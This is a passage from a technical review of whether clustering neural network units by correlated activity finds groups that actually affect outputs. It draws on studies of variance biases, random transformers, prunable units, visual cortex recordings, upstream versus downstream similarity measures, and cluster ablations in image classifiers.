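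A rough calculation shows how such shares would affect a similarity graph. Suppose the easy feature accounts for half of every unit's variance, the hard feature accounts for another 5% in some units, and the rest is uncorrelated across units. Two units that carry both features with the same signs correlate at 0.55. A unit that carries both correlates at 0.50 with one that carries only the easy feature. If two units respond to the hard feature in opposite directions, they correlate at 0.45, so each is more similar to units that carry only the easy feature than to the other.

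Lampinen and colleagues raise the same worry in their follow-up. In their network, even the units that responded most to the hard feature tended to carry a stronger signal about the easy one, and they warn that clustering might group such units with units that carry only the easy signal. They did not run the clustering, but they showed that a related method fails in this way. When they kept only the two directions of greatest variance in the last hidden layer, the network still answered the easy question perfectly, but its answers to the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions.

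Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and the variance due to that feature kept growing long afterwards, especially as the network improved on the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest of the imbalance arises because a network can compute a hard feature through different intermediate steps, which spreads the related activity over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted all the variance due to its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

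The variance a feature accounts for also depends on how common the feature is. Features present in 10% of the training examples accounted for less than equally difficult ones present in half of them, although the network learned both perfectly.

Probably no simple rule, such as giving more weight to hard or rare features, can correct for this bias, because its direction can change. For pictures of single objects, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, as expected, since it was the easiest feature to learn. ResNets also learned colour most easily, but they represented shape most strongly. Small networks trained with Adam, a common training algorithm, and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, ended up representing the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one.

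The follow-up reports that the biases generally persist under weight decay, so weight decay does not reliably make a feature's variance match its role.

Because both features affect the output, the experiment does not measure how much activity was inert. The two features leave up to 45% of the variance in the last hidden layer unexplained. With only two outputs, much of the remainder may well have no effect, but nobody tested this. The tasks were also artificial. Fel and colleagues found that in ResNets trained on ordinary photographs, simpler features also tended to matter more to the network's decisions, so variance and importance may diverge less in practice than here.

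### Networks that have learned nothing

Since decoders can recover colour from an untrained classifier, some of the structure in a trained one may predate training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, published in 2025, uses sparse autoencoders to test this in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of activation patterns, called latents, and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Researchers treat the latents as candidates for the concepts a model uses.

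The experiment used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the fully trained version and on three versions with random weights. One had the weights from before training. The other two had weights redrawn at random with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and one of these kept the trained embedding table, which gives each token its first vector. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if the token was repeated.

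They then took 100 latents from each autoencoder and had another language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, explain what activates each one. The score measured how well Llama could use the explanation to tell correctly highlighted tokens from incorrectly highlighted ones. In the largest Pythia model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the control scored close to chance. But the random versions did relatively poorly in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer models had found that the scores separated trained models from random ones quite well.

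The control suggests that a random network can score so highly because any fixed network responds consistently to a token that always has the same vector. An autoencoder can therefore find a pattern that appears whenever a certain token does, and such a pattern is easy to explain. Consistent with this, latents in the random versions mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas those in the trained model became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

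A group of units with an obvious theme, found by co-activation clustering, is weak evidence that the network has learned anything. Units in a random network can correlate because the same words drive them, and a researcher who looked up those words would find a sensible-looking theme. Comparing the network with untrained copies, such as the 500 that Lange and colleagues scored, helps to rule this out. The comparison is not enough, though, because training can also create shared variance that the output does not use.

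The evidence is somewhat indirect, because the researchers scored latents one at a time and did not group units. They used one family of models and one collection of text, and they don't deny that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones. A 2024 study of models trained on chess games found much more meaningful structure in the trained versions. The activity of a random network is also not strictly irrelevant, since changing it would change the output, even though that output is worthless.

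### Units that can be removed

A more direct test is to delete units and see how the output changes. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) did this to find out why making a network wider seldom makes it less accurate. They distinguish prunable units, which one can delete without changing the output much, from redundant units, whose activations are weighted sums of the activations of other units in the same layer. A unit can be either one without the other, though people often treat the two as the same.

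Their argument is easy to follow with a single unit that has activation u and readout weight 1, so that the output is u. There are several ways to add a second unit without changing the output:

| Second unit | Readout weights | Correlation between the two units | Output after deleting the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the first | 1 and 0 | 1 | u, as before |
| Unrelated activity | 1 and 0 | 0 | u, as before |
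| A copy of the first | 5 and −4 | 1 | 5u |

Correlations can reveal that units are redundant, but not whether a unit can be pruned. The two cases with a copy have identical covariance tables, yet in one the second unit does nothing and in the other it cancels most of the first unit's contribution. The unit with unrelated activity is as useless as the idle copy, but it correlates with nothing, so it would not show up as part of an inert group.

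Casper and colleagues measured prunability and redundancy in image classifiers, including AlexNet, ResNets and Inception-v3, at up to five widths, from a quarter of the normal width to four times it. For prunability, they deleted units at random and estimated what share they could remove before the predicted label changed for more than 20% of the test images. For redundancy, they subtracted the number of principal components needed to account for 95% of a layer's variance from the number of units in the layer. With two exceptions, doubling a network's width more than doubled the numbers of prunable and redundant units, so a larger proportion of the units in wider networks were apparently unnecessary.

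The balance between the two kinds depended on the size of the random weights at the start of training. With small starting weights, wider AlexNets gained many prunable units, and correlations in the last convolutional layer rose only slightly. With larger starting weights, they gained fewer prunable units and the correlations rose much more. Accuracy held up in both cases. The correlations in a layer can therefore depend on a setting unrelated to the task.

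Both kinds of unit also appeared in small networks trained on uncorrelated inputs, although their number grew more slowly with width. So the data cannot be the only source of redundancy.

These numbers probably overstate how much of a network is dispensable. They treat changing one label in five as negligible, which is a lot of damage. The redundancy count also assumes that the last 5% of the variance doesn't matter, but in the network of Lampinen and colleagues, a feature responsible for half of the output accounted for only about 5% of the variance. Random deletion gives an average and does not identify particular units. Casper and colleagues did not check whether the prunable units correlated with one another, so their results show that networks contain many units with little effect, but not that these units form tight groups.

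### Shared activity in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists cannot directly read the connection weights between brain areas, but they can record two areas at once and find which patterns of activity in the first predict activity in the second. João Semedo and colleagues did this in 2019 with V1 and V2, two closely connected areas of the visual cortex. The Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019) describes how they related the activity of one population of V1 neurons both to V2 and to a second population in V1. The second V1 population was a comparison, showing how much of V1's shared activity there is to predict.

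Semedo's thesis, *Inter-Area Communication in the Brain* (2018), reports that fluctuations in V2 relate to a small subset of V1's activity patterns, which it calls a communication subspace. These patterns are distinct from the largest fluctuations that V1 neurons share. This result is the closest biological parallel to the six-unit example. The largest shared fluctuations contribute most to the covariances between V1 neurons, so groups based on those covariances would mainly reflect activity that does not predict V2.

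A later study with a similar design, *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model*, used electrodes to record 111 neurons in V1 and 37 in V2 while anaesthetised primates viewed striped patterns. The researchers drew two samples of 37 from the V1 neurons, so that each comparison involved equal numbers, and subtracted the average response to leave the fluctuations around it. In *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, a mathematical model of the two areas also needs fewer activity patterns to predict V2 than to predict other V1 neurons.

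Predicting V2 activity from V1 activity is weaker evidence than deleting activity, because a third area might drive both areas. V1 activity that does not predict the activity of a few dozen V2 neurons could also still affect other neurons there or elsewhere in the brain. Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, came closer to a causal test. They briefly silenced either V1 or a higher visual area, LM, in mice and recorded what changed in the other. Each area influenced the other, but the set of affected neurons changed within a tenth of a second, and LM's influence on V1 shifted even faster when the image predicted a reward. Activity with no effect at one moment may therefore have an effect shortly afterwards, so it is hard to label any group of neurons as permanently inert.

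### Activity driven by movement

In the visual cortex, an animal's own movements are a large source of shared activity that has little to do with what it sees. In work published in 2019, Stringer and colleagues recorded more than 10,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice in the dark. The neurons were still active, in at least 100 distinguishable patterns. The strongest pattern followed running speed and pupil size, and a 16-number summary of the mouse's facial movements predicted about 45% of the explainable variance. *Scale-free behavioral dynamics directly linked with scale-free cortical dynamics*, which analyses the same data, reports nine recordings from seven mice, lasting about an hour and a half on average.

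When the mice saw images, the movement-related activity continued, and the response to the images appeared along directions perpendicular to it. Someone who knew these directions could separate the two signals. But clustering assigns whole neurons to groups, and a neuron can carry both signals. Two neurons with different visual preferences might end up in the same group because both become more active when the mouse runs.

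The mice in the dark had no task, so their movement signals were unrelated to vision rather than to a task. Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, imaged the cortex of animals performing a task they knew well. Movements dominated activity across the whole cortex, and the movements that the task did not require contributed most. The brain may still use this activity, since an animal may need to know that it is moving to interpret what it sees. Neither experiment removed the movement signals to see what would change.

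*Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* modeled the activity of each neuron in a frontal area of the mouse brain using both the task and the animal's movements and posture. On held-out trials, the model explained an average of 32.8% of the variance, and more than 85% in some neurons. Movement and posture could not fully explain the traces of earlier trials in the recordings. Subtracting movement-related activity before clustering these neurons would therefore leave some task-related structure, along with much activity that neither the task nor the movements explain.

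## Comparing clusters by shared inputs with clusters by shared effects

None of these experiments grouped units, so they don't show how much the groups would change if researchers clustered units by their effects instead of their activity. Lange and colleagues tested this by grouping the units in each hidden layer of more than 300 small digit classifiers in eight ways. Four of the groupings were based on how units respond to inputs and four on how they affect the output, and the two sets of groups had little in common.

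### Four measures of similarity

Each measure assigns a number S_ij to every pair of units i and j in a layer. The most familiar measure is the absolute covariance, S_ij = |C_ij|.

Input sensitivity uses derivatives instead of activations. Write ∂h_i/∂x_p for the rate at which unit i's activation changes when pixel p changes slightly. Then

S_ij = (1/K) · |Σ (∂h_i/∂x_p)(∂h_j/∂x_p)|, summing over all K inputs and all pixels.

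Two units are similar on this measure if the same small changes to an image would affect both units' activations. In the first hidden layer of a rectifier network, a unit's derivatives are its input weights when it is active and zero otherwise. The measure is therefore the overlap between two units' input weights, multiplied by the share of images on which both are active.

In a linear network, input sensitivity is W_in W_inᵀ (leaving aside absolute values), which is the formula for the hidden covariances without the input covariance matrix. Correlations between pixels therefore affect the hidden covariances but not input sensitivity. Both are still upstream measures, because neither depends on what later layers do with the units.

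Output sensitivity is the downstream counterpart. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives ∂y_o/∂h_i, which give the change in each output score y_o when unit i changes slightly. The measure is

S_ij = (1/K) · |Σ (∂y_o/∂h_i)(∂y_o/∂h_j)|, summing over all inputs and output scores.

It is large when nudging either unit would shift the ten digit scores in the same way, or in exactly opposite ways.

The other downstream measure uses the Hessian, a table of second derivatives, here of the loss L with respect to the activations:

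S_ij = (1/K) · |Σ ∂²L/∂h_i∂h_j|, summing over the inputs.

Each entry shows how much unit i's effect on the loss changes when unit j changes. The idea comes from Lipson, who argued in 2007 that a part of a system is less modular when its contribution depends more on elements outside that part.

Every measure also has a normalised version, which divides S_ij by √(S_ii S_jj), or by a small constant if that is larger. This keeps the values between 0 and 1 and turns absolute covariance into absolute correlation. Lange and colleagues included it partly because the clustering algorithm they used was developed mainly on unweighted graphs.

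*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher et al., 2023) makes a similar distinction for whole networks, between comparing their activations and comparing their outputs.

### The experiment on digit classifiers

For the first version of the study, from March 2022, Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks with two hidden layers of 64 units on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They trained nine networks at each of 30 settings of regularisation, which reduces a network's tendency to fit accidental patterns in its training data. Nine settings varied weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.1. Seven varied an L1 penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which tends to push many of them to zero. Fourteen varied the probability of dropout from 5% to 70%.

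Lange and colleagues discarded 21 networks that scored below 80% on test images, all trained with extreme regularisation. That left 249 trained networks and the 500 untrained ones. They searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score Q for each measure in each layer. They then compared groupings by element similarity, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when one grouping largely predicts the other.

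Measures from the same family mostly grouped the same units together, but the groupings from the two families had little in common. Normalising a measure changed the clusters little, and switching between the two measures within a family changed them moderately. The version published in June 2022 added networks with 256 units per layer and networks with five hidden layers, and Lange and colleagues found the same division between families in both.

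A reviewer pointed out that a layer may have many quite different groupings with almost equally high Q, so two measures could produce different groups even if their similarity tables were much alike. Lange and colleagues therefore calculated the Q of each measure's groups on the other measure's table and averaged the two scores. Groups that differed only by accident would still score well on each other's tables. This test largely confirmed the original pattern.

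Comparing trained with untrained networks helps explain the pattern. The upstream measures came to agree with one another only through training, while the downstream measures agreed about as well in untrained networks as in trained ones. Training also raised agreement between the two families, but only slightly.

Some networks departed from these averages. With weak regularisation of any kind, even the upstream measures agreed little with one another, so covariance clusters in such a network may not show which units respond to the same small changes in an image. With a strong L1 penalty, the upstream measures agreed moderately with the downstream measures, but only with those that were not normalised. This may be because a strong penalty removes both the input and output weights of units the network doesn't need, which shrinks their entries in both kinds of table.

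These results may not generalise, because all the networks were small and learned the same easy task. Lange and colleagues found similar numbers of clusters in trained and untrained networks, and they suspect that the number reflects the images more than anything learned. They also say it is unclear whether recognising digits has a meaningful modular solution. If it does not, two methods could disagree because the layer has no clear groups to find. They consider it plausible that the two families would agree better in larger models and on more structured tasks.

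### Dropout and near-copies

Lange and colleagues made four predictions beforehand, and all were wrong to some degree. One was that the eight measures would broadly agree. The other three concerned regularisation.

Weight decay raised modularity (Q), although it was expected to have almost no effect because rotating a layer's weights leaves the penalty unchanged but changes which units cluster. An L1 penalty had a surprisingly weak effect, much like that of weight decay, although it was expected to raise Q by thinning out the connections between groups. In the wider networks, the L1 prediction did somewhat better, at least for downstream measures, until the penalty became strong enough to damage performance.

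The prediction about dropout failed most clearly. Lange and colleagues expected dropout to lower modularity by spreading each function over many units, but it raised Q more than either penalty did, especially for upstream measures. The number of clusters barely changed, so the increase came from a sharper contrast between units in the same cluster and units in different ones. Units within a cluster had become near-copies of each other, perhaps so that when dropout removes one, another can supply the same information.

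The four-unit example shows how this raises the score. If the correlation within each pair is 0.5 and all other correlations are 0.1, the division into pairs has a Q of about 0.214. Raising the correlation within the pairs to 0.9 increases Q to 0.318, though the pairs are unchanged. Q can therefore rise without the network dividing its work more cleanly, and Lange and colleagues say that the dropout effect has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module.

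Other work supports the finding about copies. In *Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022), small networks with one hidden layer were trained to imitate a network with a single hidden unit. The input weights of all the hidden units lined up along two directions when the networks were trained with dropout, but not otherwise. CHAI (2021), the research centre behind *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, reports that networks trained with pruning and dropout were often easier to divide by their weights than random networks with the same distribution of weights. Lange and colleagues suggest that redundancy may also explain this result.

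The original intuition was partly right, though. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (2018) proves that in linear networks with one hidden layer, dropout tends to equalise the size of the weights entering and leaving each unit, which is a kind of spreading out. But if a network spreads one function evenly over twenty units, those units may well be near-copies, which a clustering algorithm will put in the same cluster.

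Relative to the other penalties, the effect was weaker in the wider networks and stronger in the deeper ones. In the deeper networks, upstream measures showed the largest effect in early layers, while downstream measures showed it in late layers, which is further evidence that the two families of measures detect different things.

### Does clustering by effect solve the problem?

If covariance cannot identify inert groups because it leaves out the later layers, one remedy is to cluster by a downstream measure. This works in the six-unit example. The output is h_1 + h_2, so the output sensitivity of two units is the absolute product of their readout weights, which is 1 for units 1 and 2 and zero for every other pair.

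Units 3 to 6 therefore have rows of zeros. Lange and colleagues remove such rows before clustering and assign the units to a separate "unused" cluster. The only edge left joins units 1 and 2, so all three errors caused by using covariance are gone.

Trained weights are rarely exactly zero, however. Suppose units 5 and 6 each have a readout weight of 0.001:

| Pair | Readout weights | Correlation | Output sensitivity | Normalised output sensitivity |
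|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 5 | 1 and 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.000001 | 1 |

With a single output, normalisation removes the size of the readout weights and leaves nothing else to compare, so two nearly useless units look exactly as similar as two important ones. With ten outputs, the normalised measure is more informative because it compares the pattern of each unit's effects across the ten scores, but it still doesn't reflect the size of those effects.

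In this example, leaving out the normalisation does not change the grouping with the highest Q, which still puts units 1, 2, 5 and 6 in one cluster. Under the null model, units of low degree have low expected edge weights, so the weakness of their edges does not count against grouping them together. The diagonal of the unnormalised table gives the size of each unit's effect, which is 1 for units 1 and 2 and 0.000001 for units 5 and 6. The clustering procedure sets this diagonal to zero. A researcher could use the diagonal before clustering to remove units with negligible effects, but would have to choose a threshold.

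Output sensitivity has a blind spot that mirrors covariance's. In the last hidden layer of these classifiers, the derivatives are the readout weights, so they do not depend on the images. A seventh unit that always outputs zero but has a readout weight of 1 would never contribute to the output, yet it would have the same output sensitivity as units 1 and 2.

In earlier layers the derivatives do vary with the input, but there are other difficulties. A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a unit. Suppose the output is σ(8h), where h is the unit's activation and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off near 0 and 1. At h = 1 the output is 0.9997 and its derivative with respect to h is only about 0.003, so the unit looks unimportant, yet setting h to zero would lower the output to 0.5. The derivative is small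 because the unit has already pushed the output close to its maximum. Rectifiers cause a similar problem, since no gradient passes through a later unit that is switched off.

Averaging can also hide effects, because both sensitivity measures sum over inputs before taking the absolute value. If two units push the scores in the same direction on half the images and in opposite directions on the other half, the terms can cancel and leave a similarity of zero.

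The Hessian has two further problems. It measures interactions, so a unit that changes the loss at a constant rate, whatever the other units do, has a row of zeros even if removing it would change the loss a great deal. With cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classifiers, the Hessian also mostly reflects the images that the network classifies with low confidence. The second derivative of the loss with respect to one digit's score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives that digit. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.999.

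The same algebra suggests why the downstream measures agree before training. In a rectifier network with this loss, the Hessian for each input is JᵀMJ, where J is the Jacobian and M is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the ten scores. An untrained network gives each digit a probability of roughly 0.1, so M has entries of about 0.09 on the diagonal and −0.01 elsewhere. M is close to a tenth of the identity matrix, which would make the Hessian about a tenth of JᵀJ, the quantity used to compute output sensitivity. The two downstream measures are then nearly the same calculation, so their agreement is weak evidence that either detects groups created by training.

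Even when neurons are clustered by their estimated effects, a single cluster can have little effect on the output. In a language-model example from *ADAG* (2026), setting most clusters to zero individually hardly changed the model's leading answer, although a few clusters changed it a lot.

Downstream similarity improves on covariance for one purpose, identifying units that later layers don't use. It is less convincing as a complete replacement because it needs separate checks on the size of each unit's effect and on whether the unit is ever active.

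### Earlier groupings that used both inputs and outputs

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino had already tried to combine the two kinds of information in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017). They grouped units with strong connections to the same units in the layers before and after. The grouping depended on the threshold for a strong connection, and the method did not identify what each group did.

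*Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), by the same researchers, measured what such groups do. They replaced one input with its average value and recorded how much a group's activations changed. Then they replaced all the group's activations with their averages and recorded how much each output changed. In a network trained to recognise ten simple line drawings, such as hearts and arrows, five of the groups in the input layer had relatively little effect on any output. One of these groups was made up of pixels around the edge of the image. These were groups of pixels rather than neurons, but they show that a procedure can return a coherent group that has little effect on the network's outputs, and that measuring effects afterwards can reveal this.

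Replacing an activation with its average avoids several problems with derivatives. For a linear output, this typically changes the output by |a_i| times the standard deviation of h_i, which is zero if the output does not use the unit or the unit never varies. Replacement also works better than a derivative for a unit that has pushed a sigmoid to its limit, because the change in activation is not infinitesimal.

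The next step was to cluster units by these measurements. *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition* (2018) gives each unit a list of numbers, one for each input's effect on the unit and one for the unit's effect on each output. It then approximates these lists using a small number of typical input-output profiles, and a unit can belong partly to several. As a test, Watanabe and colleagues generated data from three independent networks, trained one large network on the combined data, and recovered the three parts. This was an easy case because each part had its own inputs as well as its own outputs, so clustering by inputs alone could have found the same groups.

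Measuring units one at a time can miss their effects when some units are copies of one another. For example, suppose three units always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 equally often, and the output is 1 whenever their sum exceeds 1.5. Replacing one unit with its average of 0.5 gives a sum of 0.5 or 2.5, so the output never changes and each unit appears useless. Replacing all three makes the output constant. This problem matters in practice because dropout encourages near-copies.

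Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, replaced the measured effects with each unit's correlations with every input and every output. Lange and colleagues describe this loosely as using correlations between hidden units. The change let the method distinguish positive from negative relations between a unit and an output, but the method no longer measured causal effects. A unit can correlate with an output without affecting it, as unit 3 does in the six-unit example. A unit can also affect an output while correlating with it only weakly. If the output were h_1 − h_3, unit 1 would have a readout weight of 1 but a correlation of only 0.22 with the output.

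In a network that predicted food prices, one cluster correlated at less than 0.2 with all three outputs, and Watanabe inferred that it did not significantly affect the predictions. It may well have had no effect, but only an intervention could establish that. A cluster in a digit classifier had similarly low correlations with all ten outputs.

The food-price network also had three large clusters that correlated with the outputs in much the same way but used different information, one of which depended strongly on the season. A method that used only outputs would probably have merged them. Combining inputs and outputs preserves such distinctions, but their balance is somewhat arbitrary. Watanabe's digit images had 196 pixels and ten possible labels, so 196 of the 206 numbers describing each unit concerned the input.

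### Which grouping is right?

The disagreement that Lange and colleagues found is compatible with covariance clusters being correct. Two units can detect the same pen stroke but support different digits, or detect different strokes but support the same digit. Grouping units by the strokes they detect and grouping them by the digits they support would then give different clusters, each accurate for the property it uses. Watanabe makes the related point that no criterion can establish which clustering of a network is best, because nobody has mathematically defined what makes a clustering informative.

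Someone who wants to know how a network produces its output can test a grouping by removing a group and checking whether this has the predicted effect. Lange and colleagues did not remove any groups. Their results show that covariance clusters poorly predict downstream clusters, but not how many covariance clusters had no effect on the output.

There appears to be no published replication of their comparison on larger networks. Two studies from 2026 are indirectly relevant. In one, *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, an extra term in the training loss pushed each unit of a small digit classifier towards responding to a single digit. The pathways that contributed to each digit's score, estimated from gradients and activations, also overlapped less. Upstream and downstream structure can therefore change together when the loss pushes units to specialise, but this is little evidence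 that they do so in ordinary training.

In the other study, *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on 11 cognitive tasks. For two unrelated tasks, they grouped units by how much each unit's activity varied during one task compared with the other. This is an upstream criterion, although it requires knowing the tasks, which co-activation clustering does not. They then removed each group and scored how selectively this damaged the group's own task.

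The result depended on the activation function. In networks with softplus, a smooth version of the rectifier, 74% of units were specialised for one task and the score was 0.59. In networks with tanh, which levels off at both ends, 30% of units were specialised and the score was 0.00, because removing either group did too much damage to the other task. Saha and colleagues raised the tanh score only to 0.08 by searching for a better assignment of units, but to between 0.37 and 0.47 by searching for weighted combinations of units instead.

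A better similarity measure would probably not have made the clustering work in the tanh networks, because no division of individual units seemed to separate the tasks well. The softplus result is more encouraging for upstream methods, but it does not necessarily hold in other networks. Lange and colleagues used rectifiers, which behave much like softplus, and their upstream and downstream clusters still differed.

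## Removing whole clusters from image classifiers

The direct way to find out whether a cluster matters is to remove it and see how much worse the network performs. Removing any 30 channels from a layer may do some harm, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of removing random groups of the same size from the same layer. Shlomi Hod, Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, which they posted in 2021 and revised in 2022.

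### Nineteen random groups for every cluster

Hod and colleagues trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 256 units each and a small convolutional network on handwritten digits. They also trained a VGG network with 13 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained five copies of each network. For ImageNet, they used pretrained VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-18 models.

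They built two graphs for each network. The weight graph joins units in adjacent layers by the absolute value of the weight between them. The correlation graph joins units by their squared Spearman correlation, an ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of values. It equals 1 whenever one unit's activation always rises with the other's, even if the relationship is curved. They measured activations before the rectifier because how far a unit falls below zero may also carry information.

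Spectral clustering then divided each graph into 16 clusters for the smaller networks and 32 for the ImageNet models. One version clustered the whole network at once, and another clustered one layer at a time together with the adjacent layers. A cluster from the whole-network version could span several layers, so the researchers split it by layer and tested each piece separately. They left out pieces with a single unit and pieces that filled a layer. For every remaining group, they drew 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

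They defined a group's importance as the drop in test accuracy after they set all weights into and out of the group to zero. They built the clusters without using the test images.

To measure coherence, the researchers used gradients to design an image that would excite the group as strongly as possible, then summed the absolute values of the group's activations before the rectifier. If one image can excite a whole group, the units in that group probably respond to related features. Two other measures of coherence were whether removing the group hurt performance on some classes much more than others, and whether the network confidently assigned the designed image to a single class.

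The image-based score depends on the network only up to the neurons being grouped, so groups built from correlations should do well on it almost by construction. It even counts strongly negative activations, which never reach the next layer. Importance, unlike this score, depends on the later layers.

### Unusually many important groups, or an important typical group

Hod and colleagues summarised the comparisons with two numbers, which can point in opposite directions. The Fisher statistic is high when unusually many groups rank near the top of their controls. Each group gets a value p from its rank among the 20 groups (itself and its 19 controls). If it did more damage than every control, p is 0.025. If one control did more damage, p is 0.075, and so on up to 0.975. For n groups,

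F = −(1/n) · Σ ln p_i, summing over the groups.

A group that does more damage than all its controls adds 3.69 to the sum, while one that does less than all of them adds only 0.025. If the ranks are random, F averages 0.98. F can exceed this even when most groups do very little, because the top ranks add so much to the sum. For example, if three groups out of ten do more damage than all their controls and the other seven do less than all of theirs, F is 1.12.

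The effect measure concerns the typical group. Let x_i be the accuracy drop from removing group i, and let μ_i be the average drop for its controls. Then

E = (1/n) · Σ 2x_i / (x_i + μ_i).

A group that does as much damage as its average control contributes 1, a harmless group contributes 0, and no group can contribute more than 2.

This ceiling biases E slightly downward. Suppose half the groups do half as much damage as the average control and the other half do one and a half times as much. Their average damage matches that of the controls, but E is only 0.93. Random groups would also score below 1 whenever the damage they do varies. An E a little below 1 is therefore about what chance would produce, and an E above 1 is stronger evidence than it looks.

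### Coherent groups that matter no more than random ones

The results for correlation clusters, built one layer at a time, were as follows.

| Network | Importance: Fisher statistic | Importance: effect measure | Coherence: effect measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 1.69 | 0.929 | 1.026 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.46 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.56 | 0.956 | 1.379 |
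| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66 | 1.063 | 1.056 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.31 | 0.983 | not reported |

The CIFAR-10 network shows most clearly that groups of correlated neurons need not be unusually important. With 16 clusters, its coherence effect was 1.379. If all the groups were alike, this would mean that a single image could excite them about 2.2 times as strongly as random groups. Yet the importance effect was 0.956, with a standard error of 0.030, so removing a typical group did about as much damage as removing random channels. The results were similar with 8 and 12 clusters, where the coherence effect was 1.358 and 1.364, and the importance effect was 1.051 and 0.994, respectively.

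Some of these groups did matter, though. A Fisher statistic of 1.56 is far above chance, and would result if about a fifth of the groups did more damage than all 19 controls while the rest ranked at random. There is no good reason to expect an untested coherent cluster from this network to matter more than random channels, but testing all the clusters would probably find some that do.

The other networks don't all follow this pattern. In VGG-16, the typical correlation cluster was more important than random groups, although its coherence was only modestly above chance. The importance effect was 1.063 for clusters built one layer at a time and 1.129 (roughly 30% more damage) for those built from the whole network. In the small convolutional network, the whole-network clusters were less coherent than random groups, at 0.933, but their importance effect was 1.078 (with a standard error of 0.061,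 so this may be noise). Coherence was therefore a poor guide to importance in both directions.

Hod and colleagues count a high Fisher statistic as a success even when the effect measure is not high, because the method has found some specialised groups even if the typical group is unremarkable. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper from the same team, describes image classifiers as often highly clusterable and locally specialised. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, also concludes that clustering finds important and coherent groups, but adds that "not all groups of neurons found are so".

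Clustering found important groups more often than chance, so the favourable reading is fair as a claim about the method. But this result does not justify treating any particular cluster as a working part of the network.

The results also don't show how many clusters were inert, because the published tables give ranks and ratios rather than accuracy drops. Suppose removing a cluster lowers accuracy as much as removing a random group does, so that the effect measure is 1. If the drop is 5 percentage points, the cluster is clearly in use, but if it is 0.01 points, both the cluster and the random group are close to inert. The second case is realistic, because *Frivolous Units* found that wide image classifiers contain many units whose removal has little effect.

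The measures based on class labels showed significant coherence in almost no condition, so these clusters mostly did not correspond to single classes. They may have had other functions. For example, Hod and colleagues trained networks on images of two half-width digits side by side, where the correct answer was the last digit of their sum. Nearly every cluster in the first layer responded mainly to either the left or the right half. This is encouraging, but the two halves varied independently, which makes the division easy to find from inputs alone, and the evidence came from correlations with pixels, not from removing clusters.

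### Where removal misleads

Redundancy can distort the test in either direction. Suppose a layer has 20 units carrying four signals, with five copies of each, and later layers need only one copy of each signal. Clustering by correlation gives four groups of five, and removing any of them destroys a signal. A random group of five contains every copy of some signal only about once in 3,900 draws, so removing a cluster will almost certainly do more damage than removing any of the random groups used as controls. But if clustering splits the copies of each signal between two groups, removing either group does no harm, and all eight groups seem unimportant.

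Dropout encourages near-copies of neurons, which could explain some of the high Fisher statistics. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that groups of copies would be coherent and perhaps important in a less interesting way, but they give two reasons to think redundancy is not the whole explanation.

One argument is that correlation clusters should detect copies more readily than weight clusters, yet they were not reliably more important or coherent. This argument is reasonable for importance but weaker for coherence in the CIFAR-10 network, where correlation clusters scored 1.379 and weight clusters built one layer at a time scored only 1.013.

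Their other reason is that clusters remained important in CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout or weight decay, which should contain fewer copies. But the appendix gives almost exactly the same numbers for these networks in its removal and designed-image tables, so one set must be a copying error. The standard errors are about a tenth of those for the other CIFAR-10 removal tests but similar to those for the designed images, so the numbers probably belong to the designed images. That would leave no published removal results for the networks without regularisation.

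Setting units to zero can also make a useless group look important, because it may put the network in a state that no image would produce. Suppose a group contributes 5 to a unit in the next layer for every image, and that unit has a bias of −5. The group carries no information about the image, but setting it to zero lowers that unit's input by 5, which could ruin the classification.

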